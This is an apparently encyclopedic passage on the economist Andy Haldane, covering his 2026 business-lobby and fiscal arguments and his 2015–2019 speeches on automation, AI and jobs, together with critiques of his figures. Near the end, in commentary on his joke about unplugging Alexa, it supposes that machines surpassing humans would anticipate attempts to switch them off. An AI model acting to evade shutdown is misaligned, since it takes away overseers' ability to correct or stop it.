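The other scar is psychological. Because governments absorbed so much of the cost, British households and companies came through with modest debts and now save more than they spend. They could afford to invest, but showed little sign of doing so. In *My mission to ignite Britain’s animal spirits*, an interview with Ali Lyon of City AM in spring 2026, Haldane attributed this to a loss of nerve. He thought that after so many shocks, a "small puff of air" was enough to make people save instead of spend. "Animal spirits" is John Maynard Keynes's phrase for the confidence that leads people to invest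 when they can't calculate the odds. Haldane called the lack of risk-taking and enterprise by far the biggest reason for 20 years of weak growth, whereas he had earlier emphasised poor management and slow adoption of new technology.

The BCC's own survey fits the idea. In October 2026 more companies expected to grow, but only 17% planned to increase investment, the lowest share since the pandemic, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Haldane urges Chancellor to "do no further harm" to business at Budget*. But the survey can't distinguish companies that are afraid to invest from those that expect poor returns. That would require knowing whether companies were passing up projects they expected to be profitable. Haldane's own remedies suggest that poor returns are part of the problem. In the spring interview he called the tax system "the very definition of madness" and complained of a "regulatory quagmire",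 and both taxes and regulation add costs that reduce returns.

Haldane was cautious then about asking the government for money, and thought the state could not afford another general bailout. After the Iran war pushed up energy prices, other business groups wanted relief from the levies on companies' energy bills. Haldane preferred wider support for industries that use a lot of energy, and a price-comparison service to help smaller companies find cheaper contracts.

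### Advising Andy Burnham

In June 2026 Haldane was one of the main advisers to Andy Burnham's by-election campaign in Makerfield, according to Alencar (2026) in *Former Burnham adviser backs Badenoch’s economic plan*. Burnham, the Labour mayor of Greater Manchester, was seeking a seat in Parliament and the leadership of his party. He became prime minister in July with a promise to reverse 40 years of "wrong turns", including deindustrialisation and regional inequality, as Self (2026) recounts in *Andy Burnham needs more than ‘breathing space’*. This promise was close to the White Paper's agenda.

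That summer, Haldane proposed steering the billions spent on tax relief for pension savers towards British companies, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Tie pension tax relief to British investment, says Burnham's economic adviser*. This would give companies more capital, but it would also reward savers for buying shares they might otherwise consider a poor investment.

He also wanted to replace the "triple lock", under which the state pension rises each year by inflation, average wage growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. Over time, the pension therefore tends to grow faster than both prices and wages. If inflation is 5% and wage growth is 2% in one year, and the reverse in the next, prices and wages each rise by about 7% over the two years, while the pension rises by about 10%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated that the policy could cost up to £40 billion more a year by 2050. Haldane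 argued that it had achieved its purpose, since pensioner poverty had fallen to a relatively low level.

He never took a formal role in the government. He explained in October that some distance helped in "speaking truth to power" (Jones, 2026, *Haldane warns Burnham UK is on 'thin ice' before Budget*).

### "Is Keynesianism dead?"

On 5 September 2026, in a Financial Times article called *Is Keynesianism dead?*, Haldane questioned whether governments with large debts could still revive their economies by borrowing and spending. Keynes had argued in the 1930s that governments should do this in a slump, when frightened households and companies all try to save at once. Their spending cuts reduce everyone's income, because one person's spending is another's income.

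The theory relies on a multiplier. Suppose the government borrows £10 billion and spends it on wages, and people spend half of any extra income. The workers spend £5 billion of their pay, the people who receive that spend £2.5 billion, and so on, until total spending has risen by £20 billion, giving a multiplier of 2.

Haldane described three ways in which high debt can undo this:

- *Expected taxes.* People may save more because they expect the government to raise taxes later to repay its debts.
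- *Borrowing costs.* Investors may demand higher interest, fearing that the government will default or let inflation erode what it owes.
- *Monetary policy.* A central bank that is already worried about inflation may raise interest rates to cancel out the stimulus.

In the invented example, suppose people hold back £4 billion to prepare for higher taxes, higher borrowing costs prevent £4 billion of investment, and the central bank's response prevents £3 billion more. The £10 billion stimulus has then reduced other spending by £11 billion, a net loss of £1 billion that the multiplier turns into £2 billion. By the same logic, a government could make its economy grow by borrowing less.

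Haldane cited two studies. Francesco Giavazzi and Marco Pagano found that cutting government deficits stimulated demand in Ireland and Denmark in the 1980s. Ilzetzki, Mendoza and Végh found, across 44 countries, that stimulus held back growth where public debt was above 60% of GDP, a level every G7 country now exceeds. He added that long-term interest rates in the G7 had risen by about 4 percentage points since the pandemic, and that research by David Aikman had found bond markets becoming more sensitive to bad news about deficits. He concluded that Keynesianism was "potentially defunct", except where governments borrowed purely for public investment.

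The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Haldane wrote that Greece, Portugal, Spain, Italy and Ireland had also grown through cuts this century, but the Greek economy shrank by about a quarter during its debt crisis, while the government was making deep cuts. Ilzetzki and colleagues also found that stimulus had little effect in countries with floating exchange rates. Britain's exchange rate floats, so their results would predict a weak effect there even if its debts were low.

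Haldane's own warning about inflation in February 2021 is another counterexample. British public debt was already far above 60% of GDP, and one of his reasons was that huge government deficits were adding to demand. The main difference in 2026 was monetary policy. In 2021 the Bank was holding interest rates at 0.1% and buying government bonds, whereas by September 2026 central banks were raising rates. This suggests that his third channel matters more than the level of debt, since a central bank determined to bring down inflation will offset a stimulus even when government debt is small.

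Two economists on the left replied on 10 September. In *Is Keynesianism dead?*, Bill Mitchell (2026), a founder of Modern Monetary Theory, objected that other researchers had disputed the data and methods of every study Haldane cited, and that Haldane had left out the qualifications. The theory's supporters hold that a government that issues its own currency can always pay its debts, so inflation is the real limit on its spending. In a reply with the same title, Michael Roberts (2026), a Marxist, called Haldane's article a new argument for austerity. He pointed out that debt had jumped during financial crashes and the pandemic, not because welfare had become more generous. British welfare spending was 10.8% of GDP in 2025–26, lower than in 2012–13. But Haldane agreed that crises had caused the debt, so Roberts's point is more relevant to which spending to cut than to whether borrowing still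 works. Roberts also rejected the Keynesian multiplier, but for a different reason. He thinks government spending raises growth only if it raises profits.

### Warnings on spending and tax

On 16 September Haldane applied the argument to Burnham, telling LBC radio that markets suspected the government of being "tax-and-spend" socialists "with better TikTok videos", and that its weakness was its failure to cut spending (Alencar, 2026, *Haldane warns Burnham against 'socialists with better TikTok videos'*). Burnham hit back the same day and warned the public to expect a difficult Budget (Armstrong, 2026, *Burnham warns of 'challenging' Budget after 'TikTok socialists' jibe*).

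At Labour's conference Burnham promised to scrap the triple lock, as Haldane had advised, and to use the savings to fund social care. Haldane called scrapping it a "good first instalment" but complained that Burnham had spent the money at once. He told CNBC that Britain was "skating on pretty thin ice" and that companies felt "taxed out". He wanted the government to reassure investors by cutting spending. But most of the saving from scrapping the triple lock would arrive over decades, so keeping it all would have done little for the deficit in the next few years.

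In September, the economist Simon Wren-Lewis had favoured raising taxes instead, in *How should the government meet its Golden Rule when debt interest increases?* (Wren-Lewis, 2026). He noted that the cost of debt interest had risen by about 2% of GDP, nearly as much as the defence budget. The government's fiscal rule requires taxes to cover day-to-day spending, so the government had to raise taxes or cut something else. Either would satisfy the rule, so Haldane's case for cuts depends on the further claim that higher taxes would damage growth more than lower public spending would. As president of a business lobby group, Haldane was speaking for people who would have to pay some of those taxes.

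By 20 October he had moved further from Burnham. He wrote in the Financial Times that the Conservatives' plans to cut business taxes, employment taxes, regulation and public spending were "better suited" to reviving growth. He also opposed a windfall tax on banks, an extra tax on unusually high profits, because investors in any British business would see that the state might take their profits too. That week in Gateshead he urged the chancellor, John Healey, to "do no further harm to business" and argued that local leaders needed real powers to raise and spend money, a view he had held since his time at the Industrial Strategy Council.

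Healey delivered the Budget on 28 October. Haldane gave it four out of ten, as Lyon (2026) reported in *Burnham's former economic adviser gives Budget a four out of 10*. He thought it raised spending and tax slightly but did nothing to convince bond investors that debt would fall. He thought Britain had a temporary reprieve because markets were more worried about France, and he had wanted Healey to build a larger safety margin before that changed. He also saw a 50% chance that the economy would be in worse shape in a year.

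## Automation and AI in his speeches and interviews

Haldane gave his main speeches on automation and AI between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT and similar chatbots existed. His best-known warning, from around 2016, was about what British companies' investment might do to workers once machines could think, whereas in 2026 he worried that these companies were too nervous to invest. He usually treated AI as one part of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" that also included robotics, biotechnology and big data, and followed those of steam, electricity and computing.

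### "Labour's share"

In "Labour's share", his speech to the Trades Union Congress on 12 November 2015, Haldane asked whether new technology puts people out of work. He described two opposing effects. Machines displace workers by taking over their jobs. But they also make goods cheaper, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things and creates work for the people who supply them. Economists call this second effect compensation.

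Suppose a bakery sells 1,000 loaves a day and pays ten workers £100 each. A new oven lets five workers make the same number of loaves, and the bakery passes the £500 saving on to customers by taking 50p off each loaf. Five bakers lose their jobs, but customers now have an extra £500 a day to spend elsewhere, enough to pay five other people £100 each. Anyone who counts only the lost bakery jobs commits the "lump of labour" fallacy, the assumption that the amount of work is fixed. The bakers may still be unable to do the new jobs.

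Haldane thought that, in the long run, the gains from new technology had made up for the jobs it displaced. Since 1750, UK productivity had grown by about 1.1% a year and real wages by 0.9%. About half the population had a job in 2015, much as in the early 19th century, and the average working week had fallen from 50 hours to about 30 in a century. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, was close to its 18th-century level.

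Over 265 years, productivity growing at 1.1% a year rises about 18-fold, while wages growing at 0.9% a year rise only about 11-fold. Rounding and different price indices may explain some of the gap. These figures are strong evidence that workers gained enormously, but weaker evidence that they gained as much as owners did.

Workers also went through decades of hardship that long-run trends do not show. In the first Industrial Revolution, factories replaced skilled artisans with unskilled workers, whose share of the UK workforce rose from about 20% in 1700 to 40% in 1850. Labour's share of national income fell in the early 19th century and recovered only later. In American manufacturing between 1850 and 1910, high-skilled jobs grew from 3% to about 12% of the total and low-skilled jobs from 58% to 65%, while mid-skilled jobs shrank from 40% to 23%. Haldane called this loss of mid-skilled jobs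 "hollowing out". Some displaced artisans learned new skills, but others competed for unskilled work, which held down its pay.

He thought computers had further reduced the share of middle-skilled jobs, because they took over mental tasks as well as manual ones. American wages had grown 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly than productivity since 1970. He calculated that the median worker would have been 40% better off if wages had kept up. The British gap was smaller, at 0.3 points a year since 1990, and he acknowledged that pay in Britain showed no clear pattern across skill levels.

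In earlier industrial revolutions, workers had stayed ahead of machines by moving into jobs that required more thinking. If machines could think too, workers might no longer be able to do this. Haldane feared that the result would be lasting unemployment, or a world in which a few people owned the robots and everyone else worked for the owners.

### The 15 million figure

The speech became famous for an estimate that automation put up to 15 million UK jobs at risk. Chu (2015) noted in *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England* that only about 31.2 million people were in work at the time.

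The estimate was based on a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford. They asked machine learning researchers to label 70 American occupations as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model relating the labels to nine features of the work, such as originality and manual dexterity, and used it to give other occupations a probability of automation. Bank staff applied these probabilities to UK occupations, multiplied each probability by the number of people employed in that occupation, and added up the results.

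For example, suppose 30 million workers fall into three equal groups, whose jobs have an 80%, 50% and 15% probability of being automatable. Multiplying each group's size by its probability gives 8 million, 5 million and 1.5 million, which add up to 14.5 million. This total is the expected number of automatable jobs and doesn't identify 14.5 million jobs that will disappear. Only the 10 million jobs in the first group are more likely than not to be automatable. The probabilities also cover only what machines could technically do, leaving out whether employers would find automation worthwhile and how many new jobs would appear.

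Haldane called the estimate of jobs at risk from automation "broad brush" and warned that such projections "may be far too pessimistic". The Bank's press notice for the speech mentioned only "many millions" of jobs. He was more confident about who was at risk. The probability of automation was highest for the lowest-paid jobs, so he thought automation could act "like a regressive income tax on the unskilled".

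The economist Paul Ormerod, in *Could Ernie replace Andy?*, found the speech more balanced than the headlines, but thought Haldane too worried about the pace of change. He argued that companies constantly create and destroy jobs, and that small net changes in employment conceal huge movement. His argument has some support, since even if all 15 million jobs disappeared over 20 years, the loss would be 750,000 a year, or about 2.4% of employment. But much ordinary movement is between similar jobs. A clerk whose employer closes can look for another clerical job, but there may be none to find if software has replaced clerks everywhere.

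David Willetts (2015), in *Robots will enrich not replace us*, also doubted that AI was about to take over. But he accepted that electricity had made some workers' skills useless, and that blacksmiths had struggled in 1920.

Another objection was to the probabilities themselves. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, pointed out that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave retail salespeople a 92% chance of automation, yet only 4% worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Using a survey of what individual workers did, Arntz and colleagues found that 10% of UK workers were at high risk, meaning at least a 70% probability of automation.

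The UK's Office for National Statistics adapted this method for England. ONS (2019) put 7.4% of jobs at high risk of automation in 2017, or about 1.5 million of the 20 million it analysed, down from 8.1% in 2011. Frey and Osborne's method would have put 35% of UK jobs in that category, according to the accompanying ONS methods article.

The ONS counted jobs in England above a cut-off probability of automation, while the Bank added up probabilities for the whole UK, so their figures of 1.5 million and 15 million can't be compared directly. Arntz and colleagues also reported an average probability of 39% for UK workers. Multiplying that by 31.2 million workers gives about 12 million, only a fifth below the Bank's figure.

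In the invented example, if better data lower the first group's probability from 80% to 60%, the sum falls only from 14.5 million to 12.5 million, but the number of workers above the 70% cut-off falls from 10 million to zero.

The counts also varied between studies. According to the ONS article, the accountancy firm PwC used a different set of features to make its predictions and put 30% of UK jobs at high risk. The consultancy McKinsey found that machines could fully automate fewer than 5% of occupations, but the figure was about 30% with a 70% cut-off.

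These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The OECD and ONS studies corrected Frey and Osborne's treatment of job titles, but they still started from the same probabilities, which reflected what experts in 2013 thought computers could do. None of the estimates was a forecast of total employment, which in the UK was about 3 million higher ten years after the speech.

### Relax, retrain, redistribute

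Haldane thought governments should prepare for mass displacement "if only on insurance grounds", and considered three responses.

*Relax* meant letting people work less. Keynes predicted in 1930 that the working week would shrink to 15 hours within a century. Haldane was doubtful, because work gives people a sense of worth and connects them to others, and he had seen what job losses did to Yorkshire in the 1980s.

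Haldane used *retrain* to mean teaching the skills that were hardest for machines. Schools concentrated on reading, writing and arithmetic, in which computers had overtaken people or were catching up. He wanted schools to give as much attention to confidence, negotiation and empathy.

*Redistribute* could mean taxing the winners, but Haldane was more interested in who owned and controlled companies. If workers held shares in the business that replaced them with robots, they would receive some of the resulting profits. This would do less for people who worked elsewhere or had no job.

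Haldane also used the speech to address a more immediate question, whether to raise interest rates. The MPC expected wages to catch up with productivity, which would push up inflation. Haldane suggested that technology might have weakened workers' bargaining power, a theme he returned to in "Pay power". If so, inflation would be only 1.6% two years later, and there was little reason to raise rates yet. Inflation was in fact about 3% in late 2017, largely because the pound had fallen after the Brexit vote. But pay growth, the part of the forecast that depended on his argument, did stay weak.

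### Institutions and the "multiversity"

By 2018 Haldane was more interested in how societies had survived earlier waves of technology. In *Ideas and Institutions*, a speech in Oxford that May, Haldane (2018) objected to the usual account of economic growth, which credits inventions such as the steam engine. He argued that people had invented windmills, mechanical clocks and the printing press centuries earlier without any lasting rise in living standards.

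He relied on work by the economic historians Steve Broadberry and John Wallis. Between 1300 and 1700, the English economy grew by an average of 5.3% a year when expanding and shrank by 5.4% a year when contracting. It spent about half the time in each state, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Since 1750, expansions have been slower, at 3.2% a year. But contractions have taken up only about 30% of the time since 1700, and have averaged 2.2% a year. Growing by 3.2% for seven years in ten and shrinking by 2.2% for the other three gives average growth of about 1.6% a year, enough to double living standards in under 50 years.

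Haldane credited institutions with making contractions rarer and milder. "Enabling" institutions, such as schools and universities, gave workers new skills. "Insuring" institutions, such as trade unions, building societies and unemployment benefits, supported them until they found new work. Without both, he argued, people who lost out from new technology might turn against it.

The dates are a problem for Haldane's argument. Economic contractions became less common from about 1700, whereas compulsory schooling in England dates from 1880 and National Insurance from 1911. Haldane did say that education and other foundations had improved before 1750, and the Bank of England dates from the 1690s. Contractions may also have become less common because of the decline of farming, which employed about half the workforce in 1700. A bad harvest does much less damage to an economy of factories and offices.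 His argument is more convincing on how to treat displaced workers than on why growth began.

Universities mostly teach thinking skills to people around the age of 20. Haldane proposed a "multiversity" that would take students at any age, because he expected people born in 2018 to have careers of 60 or 70 years, with several changes of occupation. It would also teach skills of the "head", "hands" and "heart", by which he meant creative thinking, specialised craft and dealing with people. He thought patients, for example, would still want a doctor to explain a diagnosis even if an algorithm had made it.

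Multiversities would also advise existing companies on management, robotics and AI, to help the "long tail" of unproductive firms catch up. Germany had 72 Fraunhofer institutes, which work with industry on applied research. Britain had about ten similar centres, called Catapults, which concentrated more on invention than on spreading existing technology.

Haldane returned to the multiversity in November 2018 in *The Creative Economy*, a lecture at the Glasgow School of Art (Haldane, 2018). He admitted that adult retraining had proved hard to achieve, but pointed to the Open University, with more than 170,000 students, and to Singapore, which gave people credits for training at any stage of their careers. He didn't cost the multiversity or explain how someone with a mortgage and children would live while studying, a problem the "insuring" institutions would have to address.

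### Technological unemployment and loss of control

On the BBC's *Today* programme on 20 August 2018, Haldane warned that "large swathes" of people could become "technologically unemployed", meaning that machines would replace workers faster than new jobs appeared. He expected AI to displace at least as many workers as the first three industrial revolutions had, but thought the number of new jobs was much harder to guess, according to the BBC's *Bank of England chief economist warns on AI jobs threat*. Lasting technological unemployment had not happened before, but he thought whether it would happen was now a more open question than perhaps at any time in history.

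City A.M.'s *AI could lead to mass unemployment, warns Bank of England* reported that Haldane thought AI could replace as many as 50% of jobs. In Oxford, he had said that published estimates ranged from 10% to 50% of the global workforce, depending partly on whether researchers counted whole jobs or individual tasks. He joked that he was partly to blame for this "cottage industry", as an early contributor. The article also cited a PwC forecast that AI would eliminate about 7 million UK jobs over 20 years and create 7.2 million. Total employment would then barely change, but 7 million people might still need new work, and Haldane wanted governments to prepare for that.

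In the Glasgow lecture, Haldane also looked beyond jobs to the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines surpass the human brain at every task, and said that "human control over our own destinies could be lost forever". He did not think this was the most likely outcome. He expected people and machines to develop together, each making the other more capable.

His main example was a 2016 match of the board game Go between Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move that broke centuries of human convention. In the fourth, Lee made an equally strange move and won the game. Haldane speculated that the shock of the earlier move had made Lee more creative, and noted that Go players had since learned from the machines.

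This supports the claim that people can learn from AI, but not the claim that they will keep up with it. Lee lost the other four games, and a student can learn a lot from a teacher without ever becoming as good. Haldane also said that the best chess player in the world was a human working with a machine, but by 2018 the best programs were so strong that it was doubtful a human partner still added much.

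He ended this part of the lecture by joking that if the digital assistant Alexa ever gave a better talk than he did, he could "always pull the plug". A smart speaker can be unplugged, but this is less reassuring about the singularity, because machines better than people at every task would also be better at anticipating an attempt to switch them off.

### More time for volunteering

By 2019 Haldane had become more hopeful about shorter working hours. On 22 May he gave a lecture, *The Third Sector and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Haldane, 2019), for Pro Bono Economics, a charity he had co-founded. He argued that new technology could greatly increase charities' resources. He expected AI and robotics to reduce working hours, and people to live longer in better health. Many would look for a new sense of purpose and find it in volunteering.

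The Office for National Statistics and Pro Bono Economics estimated that people would have 10 billion to 16 billion spare hours a year by 2050. Civil Society's *Fourth Industrial Revolution 'could almost double volunteering resource'* (2019) reported Haldane's "mid-range estimate" that 6 billion to 8 billion additional hours might go to volunteering, almost doubling the total. The additional hours would average two to three a week for each of about 55 million adults. Haldane also wanted schools to offer qualifications in citizenship, which he called "C-levels", covering skills such as empathy.

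Volunteering answered Haldane's 2015 objection that a life of leisure would leave people without purpose or company, but it doesn't replace wages. People who work less because they have become richer can afford to volunteer, while those who have lost their jobs to machines may need to spend the time looking for paid work. The forecast therefore depends on the redistribution he had discussed at the TUC.

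### AI and UK jobs by 2026

British companies have since adopted AI quickly. The BCC, the business group Haldane now leads, surveyed nearly 700 small and medium-sized firms and found that more than half used AI in early 2026, up from about a third in 2025 (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026, *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*). Most used general tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and only about one in ten had a system tailored to their operations. *Major jump in tech adoption*, a summary by ISER, the University of Essex institute that published the study, described the effect on staff numbers so far as "limited". This fits Haldane's earlier observation that companies can adopt a technology long before they reorganise their work around it. The survey excludes large employers, whose results could differ.

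The BCC was more pessimistic about the next few years. In June 2026 it forecast that AI and tax policies together would eliminate thousands of entry-level jobs and could raise unemployment by 400,000 by 2028, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Driven Automation Predicted to Cause Surge in UK Youth Unemployment* (2026). The forecast is the BCC's and can't be attributed to Haldane personally. It also combines the effects of AI and taxes, so it doesn't show how many jobs AI alone would eliminate.

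Youth unemployment was already rising in February, when *Jobs-pocalypse or productivi-splosion?* (Curtice, 2026) described the increase as worrying. In 2019, the ONS found that workers aged 20 to 24 were the most exposed to automation, with 15.7% of them in high-risk jobs, compared with 1.3% of those aged 35 to 39. But the occupations it rated most at risk were waiting tables, filling shelves and basic sales work. Chatbots can't wait tables or fill shelves, so a rise in youth unemployment caused by chatbots would not confirm the ONS forecast.

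In his speech to the TUC, Haldane also said he could believe that a machine might one day replace him as an economic forecaster, but thought it less likely that an "Andy Robot" would be giving such a lecture "even a decade from now". If he meant that machines wouldn't be able to give one, he was wrong. By November 2025, when the decade ended, a language model could draft a speech on labour economics in minutes, and voice-cloning software could read it aloud in his voice.

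If he meant that the TUC would still prefer a person, his claim was easier to defend. In Oxford he had argued that people might want other people to do some jobs even when robots could do them. He had been less cautious at the TUC, where he said humans had an advantage in "high-level reasoning" as well as in personal contact. AI models now write computer programs and original mathematical proofs, though hairdressing, which he had also declared safe, is still done by hand.
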